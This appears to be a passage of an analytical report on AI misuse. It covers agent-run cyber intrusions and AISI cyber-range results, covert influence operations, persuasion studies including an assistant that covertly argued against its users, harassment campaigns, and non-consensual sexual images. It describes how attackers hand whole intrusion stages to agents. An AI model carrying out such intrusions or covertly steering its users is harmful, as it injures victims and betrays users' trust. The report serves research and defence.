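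Sceptics reply that criminals without skills could already buy malware. The seller's business supports this point, because a customer with $400 needed neither programming skill nor an AI model. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that many AI tools on criminal forums promised much the same abilities as conventional ones, at similar kinds of prices. AI may therefore have changed little for the buyer, but it apparently changed a great deal for the seller. More sellers could mean lower prices and more varieties of malware for defenders to deal with.

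*AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had reached computers in actual use. This suggests that writing malware is often easier than getting it onto those computers. The figure alone doesn't show that AI leaves the success rate unchanged, because that would require a comparison with malware written without AI. Some samples may also have been experiments that nobody meant to release.

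Even if the success rate stayed constant, more malicious programs could mean more victims, as with the fake invoices earlier. But someone has to get each program onto a victim's computer, and writing code faster doesn't do that.

In most documented cases, people used AI to work faster at things they already did. Happe and colleagues concluded this after reviewing the threat reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the users were experienced. APT28 is a state-backed group, and the Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well but left much of the programming to Claude. HONESTCUE, a program that gets part of its code from Gemini, is a possible counterexample because Google suspects that its makers have only modest skills, though Google also thinks the program is probably still a proof of concept.

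AI has let at least one person with little apparent skill produce ransomware good enough to advertise, but there is no good evidence yet that such people cause much of the damage. That could change if AI also takes over breaking into victims' networks. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed hackers. The November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", reports that attackers were letting agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions.

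## Agents that carry out whole intrusions

Stealing a company's customer records takes more than a deceptive email or an exploit. The intruder also has to learn the layout of the network, get from the first computer to the one that holds the records, and copy them before anyone intervenes. An agent can now attempt the whole sequence, and its skill at the separate parts is a poor guide to whether it will finish. Suppose that an intrusion has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and that an agent has the same probability *p* of completing each one. Its probability of finishing is *p*³²:

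0.90³² ≈ 3%

0.99³² ≈ 72%

Success rates of 90% and 99% would both look good in a test of single skills, but an agent with the lower rate would almost never finish the intrusion, while one with the higher rate usually would. The calculation overstates how often real agents fail, because they can retry a failed step or look for another route, and some steps are much harder than others. It still explains how modest gains in separate skills can suddenly make an agent much more able to complete an intrusion.

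Linking the steps also removes a limit on the number of victims. An attacker who gets scripts and explanations from a chatbot still has to carry out each intrusion personally, while one with an agent can run several at once. This raises the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm, even if the agent is no more skilled than its owner.

### What is left for the person to do

An agent's level of autonomy depends on how much of the work the person still does. At the lowest level, the person plans and carries out the attack, and the AI supplies a script or an explanation on request. At the middle level, an agent proposes steps and performs them once the person approves. At the highest level, the person only sets the targets and reviews the results.

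Sophos uses a similar scale, from AI-generated through AI-augmented to AI-orchestrated attacks. Its middle category includes PROMPTSTEAL, the malware that requested commands from a model and ran whatever came back. Nobody approved those commands, which suggests the highest level, but the program's author had already decided what it would request. PROMPTSTEAL therefore had a lot of autonomy over a very small part of an attack. A description of a case needs to include how much of the intrusion the agent handled as well as how closely someone supervised it. For instance, an operator may break in by hand and leave the rest to an agent.

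Requiring a person's approval protects against accidents, such as an honest tester's agent entering a system without permission. As Happe and colleagues point out, it doesn't prevent misuse, because a criminal will approve the attack.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for testing attack skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds ranges because its simpler tests measure one skill at a time. In those tests, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025.

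The Last Ones, a cyber range, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also solved a second range, Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

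| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |

The rise from three to six could be luck. With ten attempts each, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Solving the second range is better evidence of an improvement, since no model had done so before. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure was weak evidence that it couldn't attack industrial equipment.

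Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, which a real intruder has to gain first. Most importantly, the two ranges have no active defenders (people or programs that notice an intruder and respond), and an agent is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

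### Time horizons

AISI tracks progress over time using a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a chosen reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. AISI calculates the figure from its single-skill tests rather than from the ranges. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then worked out from each model's successes and failures how long a task could be before the success rate fell below 80%.

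If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Leaving out any single model moves the revised estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software engineering tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

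Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but it is hard to tell by how much, because only six tasks in the tests would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for the ranges. AISI couldn't say whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

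### The models of autumn 2026

AISI went on to build harder ranges, and on 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. That result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

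Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. The agents were told only to gain administrative control of the research network. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges.

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median time and cost per run were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline presumably refer to the fastest run. Computing costs this low would hardly deter a criminal who hoped for a ransom.

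Several things made the test easier than AISI intended or than a real attack would be. The models ran without their safeguards, and a mistake in the range's setup gave them a better starting position than planned. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range's computers had automated protection but, as in the earlier ranges, there was nobody to investigate alerts.

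Other differences could make real networks easier or harder to attack. The simulated company was small and used no cloud services, but it had no careless employees or forgotten old machines. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means (Martin, 2026). A real organisation could therefore have better defenders than Zero Energy and still have an easier point of entry.

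AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

### Intrusions that agents carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign that Sophos considers the fullest documented example of an intrusion run by AI. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 government and critical-infrastructure targets. People set the strategy, and Claude carried out the attacks and decided what to examine next. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later analysis by Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the group broke into organisations in several countries.

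Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an espionage group whose activity matches public accounts of Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the Russian state. The group targeted ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting the stolen files, and agents revised its malware when security products began to detect it. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

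The group copied email from at least eight organisations, stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count of more than 20 covers organisations that appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live operations, so fewer may have been breached.

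The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in the same report stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victim paid. One broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of sign-in credentials from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom.

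In most of the cyber operations in the report, AI carried out or directed the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. These operations were at or near the highest level of autonomy, though Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable.

The strongest claim of autonomy concerns JadePuffer, from July 2026, which Happe and colleagues call the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. People presumably still built and started the system, and would have collected any ransom. Happe and colleagues describe the operation in a single sentence, too little to judge how much the model did alone. In the same sentence, they mention that someone used a publicly available agent framework to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

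Attackers reportedly used another public framework, ARTEX, against the European Commission. The Commission detected the first signs of the attack on 22 October 2026. The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but did not identify the attackers, and it knew of no ransom demand. Investigators later found that the attack had exposed names and email addresses of people registered with EU Academy, a Commission website (Kovacs, 2026, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*). Without the attackers' records, outsiders can't tell how much a person directed the attack.

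### A study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues looked beyond the most notable cases and studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

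They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that adds together the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. If the score multiplied these parts, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, and the company wants to notice such people early. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is, whereas the expected-harm formula, which multiplies its factors, estimates damage.

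Most of these 832 attackers used Claude for preparation, including 574 (69%) who used it to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the increase.

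They conclude that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. They use "orchestration" to mean building a system around the model that lets it chain the stages of an attack by itself. The group behind the November 2025 campaign scored the maximum of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used.

The evidence is better for the first half of that conclusion. Across all 832 accounts, technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it explains about 8% of the variation. The link might look stronger if the sample included skilled attackers whom Anthropic never caught. The evidence on orchestration comes mainly from the one campaign. Guru and colleagues couldn't count orchestration across the accounts because the catalogue has no entry for it.

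The scoring method also partly explains the finding about moving through a network, because it gives extra weight to such hands-on activities. These activities are still worth watching for, because an attacker who asks for help inside a victim's network has already broken in.

### Have lone criminals caught up with states?

Anthropic claims in its September report that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Besides the criminals, it cites a lone activist who used stolen access to AI services. CyberScoop adds that the activist targeted European political parties, and that two Chinese undergraduates described in the report used agents to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of state involvement.

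The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more restrained assessment on 24 November, which Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using ARTEX and similar frameworks with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

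Both accounts could be right about labour, since a small group that can hand routine work to agents can attack as many organisations as a much larger group once could. They differ on whether small groups can now break into the same targets as states, and Anthropic's cases don't show that small groups can. The ShinyHunters affiliates went wherever they found an opening, while the Russian group pursued particular ministries and manufacturers. Even if AI helps everyone, the gap between criminals and states may remain, because states use AI too and it doesn't give criminals a state's patience or protection from arrest.

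The NCSC's evidence is also limited because it comes from incidents that organisations noticed, and they are more likely to notice noisy attacks than quiet ones. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier. Noise also matters when interpreting the cyber range results, because an agent that sets off every alarm can solve a range with no defenders and still fail against a company with a good security team.

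The NCSC's tone changed a week later, when AISI published the Zero Energy results. The NCSC called them part of "a major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability", the title of its blog post. This need not contradict the November assessment, which described attacks people were already carrying out with cheap models, while Zero Energy tested some of the strongest models with their safeguards off. Attackers may soon have similar capabilities, because open-weight models trail the best ones by months and AISI found that their lag on cyber tasks had shrunk since 2025.

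### Are there more attacks?

Official statements changed quickly during the autumn. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in step with the number of flaws found. The report of a marked rise since September came three weeks later. These statements could all be accurate, because the earlier ones were about attacks in general and the later one was about attacks using AI, and because organisations often take weeks to discover an intrusion.

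On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The bureau named neither the attackers nor the US agencies they had targeted (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. These statements are good evidence that such attacks are happening in several sectors, but they can't show how fast the number of attacks is growing.

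Faster attacks leave less time to respond. The ShinyHunters affiliates who took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours could have finished before an employee read the first alert. The FBI recommends containing AI attacks automatically and having a person approve payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, doubts that fully autonomous AI defences are mature enough to rely on, which is partly why he expects attackers to benefit more than defenders for now. A fixed rule can disconnect a suspicious computer without autonomous AI, but a false alarm will sometimes cut off an employee who has done nothing wrong.

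## Harmful content in large volumes

Mass harmful content is material whose harm depends on how much of it there is or how many people see it, including covert propaganda, coordinated harassment, and widely spread hateful or deceptive material. One misleading post from an unknown account harms hardly anyone, whereas an intruder can do great harm by breaking into a single network.

Fraudsters also send messages in bulk, but each victim's loss is a harm in itself, even if nobody else replies. Propagandists try to sway an election or a public debate, where changing one reader's mind matters very little. Advertisers and charities also try to persuade people in large numbers, and they may change more minds than any propagandist. Influence operations differ in that the people behind them hide who they are or what they want, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)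 notes.

If a political party uses AI to write to a million voters, signs every message and checks its facts, this is not misuse, however well it works. It would be misuse if the party disguised its messages as letters from ordinary voters. Voters may dislike even the signed messages, but that doesn't make the campaign covert. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion ignores whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

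A person who runs many accounts and believes everything they post is harder to classify. Someone who opposes a new road might write as 50 invented neighbours. Each opinion is sincere, but the writer wants readers to think there are 50 opponents instead of one. This meets the definition, though the harm may be tiny. Keeping one account for work and another for a hobby does not, because it misleads nobody about how many people hold a view.

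Openly state-owned media can also be part of a covert operation. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles, some of which made fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 election. The operation was deceptive because it repeated the same story across several outlets so that they seemed to confirm it independently.

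### From cheap content to harm

Gabriel and colleagues name three ways in which AI assistants could make such content more dangerous: better quality, lower cost and more personalisation. The usual argument for concern then runs as follows:

1. AI makes harmful content cheaper, better and more personal.
2. More of it therefore reaches people.
3. People who see it change their beliefs, or the people it attacks fall silent.
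4. Elections, public debate or the targets themselves suffer.

There is good evidence that AI lowers the cost of producing harmful content in large volumes. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that apparently slanted its stories to suit whoever was paying. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which would once have required many writers and translators. One person in Bangladesh, who wanted fabricated news simple enough that "even village people understand", used a program to order it from Claude in fixed batches. This produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories.

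Propaganda takes more than writing, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its February threat report, describes a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" that uses AI but still seems to involve at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts. Propagandists also use AI for office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude write a scoring system for deciding which journalists to dismiss, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia.

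### Who sees the content

AI companies usually rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. In Category Two, it appears on several platforms, but there is little sign that real people picked it up. In Category Three, it reaches several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream media carry it. Categories Five and Six cover still wider exposure.

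Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Two of the cases OpenAI described in February reached the low end of Category Four because their operators had placed articles on news websites in Argentina and several African countries.

OpenAI gave the highest rating to a Russian operation in Latin America, which it exposed in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. According to Bot Mutiny's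 *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it rated Category Five.

| Operation | Known output | Evidence of an audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister (Anthropic) | Batches of 50 posts | None outside the network | 1 |
| French agency's fake news sites (Anthropic) | 8,913 articles | Little engagement | 2 |
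| Fake news in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | 300 stories, 1,500 headlines | Videos on three platforms, no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
| Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network (OpenAI) | Posts in several languages | One post viewed over 150,000 times | 3 |
| Pro-Russian articles by an invented scholar (OpenAI) | 53 articles under his name | African news sites; about 3,000 followers on one Facebook page | 4 |
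| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily content | FM broadcasts and local news outlets | 4 |
| Fake research centre in Latin America (Bot Mutiny) | Research, fake documents, audio scripts | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The operation with the most articles is near the bottom of the scale. The more successful ones mostly reached an existing audience through a radio station, a news website or a popular account. One batch of posts from the Rybar case shows how much an existing audience matters. An operator generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. AI had written all the posts, so the writing can't explain much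 of the difference.

An invented example shows why output is a poor measure. An operation publishes 100 articles a month, each with 50 readers. AI raises its output to 10,000 articles, but the extra 9,900 appear on new websites and get one reader each. Total readings rise from 5,000 to 14,900, so a hundredfold increase in output only roughly triples readership. One article in an outlet with 20,000 readers would have been read more times than all 10,000 combined.

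Investigators therefore look for engagement by people outside the operation, such as replies and shares, and for signs that the material has moved to new platforms or into the news. These measures can mislead too. A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia ran about a thousand fake accounts, and Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account. In another case, OpenAI discounted an account's 17,000 followers because somebody had probably taken the account over from its original owner. Even genuine views may not lead people to share the material. A YouTube channel in an operation aimed at Africa had about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared or cited its videos.

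The Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not how many people see it. The pro-Russian scholar's articles rank above the Rybar posts because news sites published them, although the Rybar network's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. Companies also seem to apply the scale loosely. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three even though it reported no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the accounts that carried them.

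A company may also have a stake in the subject it reports on. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that joined American arguments about AI. The accounts in one campaign posed as Americans who opposed data centres. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI wants to build data centres, but adds that the company didn't blame foreign propaganda for the opposition and gave the campaigns ratings of only 1 and 2.

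The second premise is therefore much weaker than the first. Content that is easy to produce doesn't automatically attract readers. But the low ratings don't prove that such operations will always fail, because AI companies sometimes catch them early. Anthropic often sees an operation while people are still planning it, and says it stopped several before they built an audience.

### Is this use widespread?

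In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread. There is now much more documentation. Anthropic's nine cases involve governments, state media, marketing firms and an exiled opposition movement, with audiences on six continents. In the Iranian half of OpenAI's October report, operators using seven invented journalists placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

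The Category Five operation is the most serious challenge to the February judgement, but it is weak evidence about AI because its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. The research centre's employees seem to have written much of its published material. OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

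The later cases suggest that professional propagandists now use AI as an ordinary office tool. Threat reports like these can't show how common such operations are. "Documented but not widespread" remains a reasonable summary, though the evidence that they exist is stronger than the evidence that they are rare.

### How persuasive AI can be

The most striking evidence for the third premise comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated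 to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, 4.6 points less than the AI did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for talking to the AI.

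The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached using the AI. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

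The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, so a propagandist may lose little persuasive power by lying. Personalisation, the third of Gabriel and colleagues' levers, has less support. The number of claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage, and studies of tailored political messages have generally found modest effects.

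Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers arranged for people to receive the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the assistant, 3,160 people entered the main experiment.

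For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version of the assistant. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

If the question had been a ballot proposal, the covert arguments would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had a barely statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary). The open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations.

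These results are compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' because persuasion outside an experiment takes two steps. A person has to receive the message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had already argued for counting both steps when comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. As a formula:

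average effect = share who receive the message × average effect on those who do

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, being in the covert group raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those who received one was 0.068, and 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035, which matches the overall result apart from rounding. Limited reach therefore roughly halved the effect. But the larger reduction was in how much the argument affected people who received it, which was less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

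After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across basic income, which is surprising because the researchers had chosen a topic that fits into conversations about jobs and money and were paying people to use the assistant. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the assistant, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. The message was also weak, since the sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

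Timing exaggerates the contrast between 1 and 21 points, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked people again, typically ten months later. If the 21 points shrank by the same proportion, about three would be left.

A covert campaign therefore faces a trade-off, because arguing at length makes people more likely to notice it. Users found even the restrained assistant slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors could detect this kind of steering by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. A later section covers other problems with assistants that work against their own users.

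Social media posts are more like the brief covert mentions than the 14-minute conversations, so Hackenburg and colleagues' results tell us little about their effects. The results are more relevant to operations that talk to people one at a time. Anthropic found one linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. Anthropic put this operation in only Category Two, but the categories measure how far an operation spreads, so they can't show how strongly it affected each contact. The contacts also had a reason to trust the activist, unlike the strangers in the experiments.

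Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as theirs could decide a close election. To achieve it, however, an operator would need to recreate something like their experiment's conditions across much of the electorate. In the experiment, people used the assistant at least ten times a week.

### Harassment

Harassment can succeed without changing anyone's opinion. If a journalist receives 5,000 abusive messages that nobody else sees, the campaign would belong in Category One, but the journalist may still stop writing. The harm depends on how much reaches the target, so the number of messages sent is informative if they arrive, even though it is a poor measure of propaganda's effect.

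The fullest account comes from a ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on the "cyber special operations". The reports described more than 100 tactics for pressuring and silencing critics in China and abroad. The tactics included false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended, a website that published personal information about more than 20 people, and a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, with pictures of a gravestone.

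Officials have reasons to exaggerate in reports to their superiors, but OpenAI found outside support for some of the claims. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that false news of Jie's death was spreading. The user also claimed that false complaints had led X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo. In November 2025, X was restricting the account, and copies with his name and picture appeared in search results, though OpenAI couldn't confirm why.

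AI's contribution is less clear. The false obituary dates from August 2023, and the posts that OpenAI traced apparently did not come from its models. The status reports mention Chinese open-weight models, but the programme also had hundreds of staff to write messages and file complaints. AI could give a much smaller group the same capacity. Anthropic describes another operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, who used Claude to plan mass complaints and bot attacks against Uyghur journalists abroad.

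The user in the same Chinese programme also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign went ahead without its help. It failed as propaganda. OpenAI found YouTube videos with at most four views and a cartoon with 108. But if hundreds of paid staff harassed a private citizen in the same way, that person might suffer a great deal.

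To assess harassment, investigators would need to know how many people an operation targeted, how much abuse reached them, and whether they lost accounts, stopped speaking or feared for their safety. AI companies mostly see the sender's side, so their reports contain little of this information. Surveys of the people targeted would be better evidence.

Some harassment also puts people in physical danger. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to draw the security forces to them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but the refusal kept the names out of that story.

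## Sexual images made without consent

A single sexual image can do serious harm, whereas a harassment campaign usually takes many messages. Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person, genuine or generated, that are made or shared without that person's consent. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects investigations, places it within the wider category of image-based sexual abuse, which also includes threats to share such images.

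Sexual images made or shared without consent are abusive whether they are real or fake. A former partner who posts a private photograph online without consent commits abuse even though the photograph is real. An adult who uses AI to make a nude picture of himself wrongs nobody, even though the picture is fake. The common name for the AI-generated kind, "deepfake pornography", misleadingly suggests that the wrong lies in the faking.

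### Four hard cases

People who think these images are wrong can have different reasons. Some see a violation of privacy, because the image exposes something the person was entitled to keep from others. Some see a violation of dignity, because it treats the person as an object for other people's use. Others appeal to sexual autonomy, arguing that everyone has the right to decide whether and how to appear sexually, and that the maker takes that decision away. Others focus on reputation and say the harm comes from what people believe about the person afterwards.

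| Case | Privacy | Dignity | Sexual autonomy | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual image clearly labelled as fake | Weak objection, since it reveals nothing true | Wrong | Wrong | Little harm while the label stays on |
| Sexual image made but never shared | Weak objection | Wrong | Wrong | No harm unless it leaks |
| Sexual image altered from a photograph the person willingly posted | Weak objection, since the original was public | Wrong | Wrong | Harm if people believe it |
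| Non-sexual satire of a politician | No objection | Possibly wrong, since satire often demeans | No objection | Possible harm, sometimes deserved |

Labeling a sexual image as fake addresses only the harm to the reputation of the person shown, and only until somebody copies the image without the label. It does not change the fact that the image was made without that person's consent.

It is harder to explain why making an image is wrong if it never leaves its maker's computer. Nobody's opinion of the victim changes, and she may never find out. Most people don't think it wrong to imagine someone sexually, and the maker could say that he has only done so with better tools. A realistic picture lasts, so other people can find or steal it, but that risk doesn't show that an image deleted within the hour wronged anyone. Somebody who thinks it did needs the dignity or autonomy account. Public opinion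 seems to lean towards seeing the making itself as wrong. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a US survey in which people strongly opposed making such images as well as sharing them.

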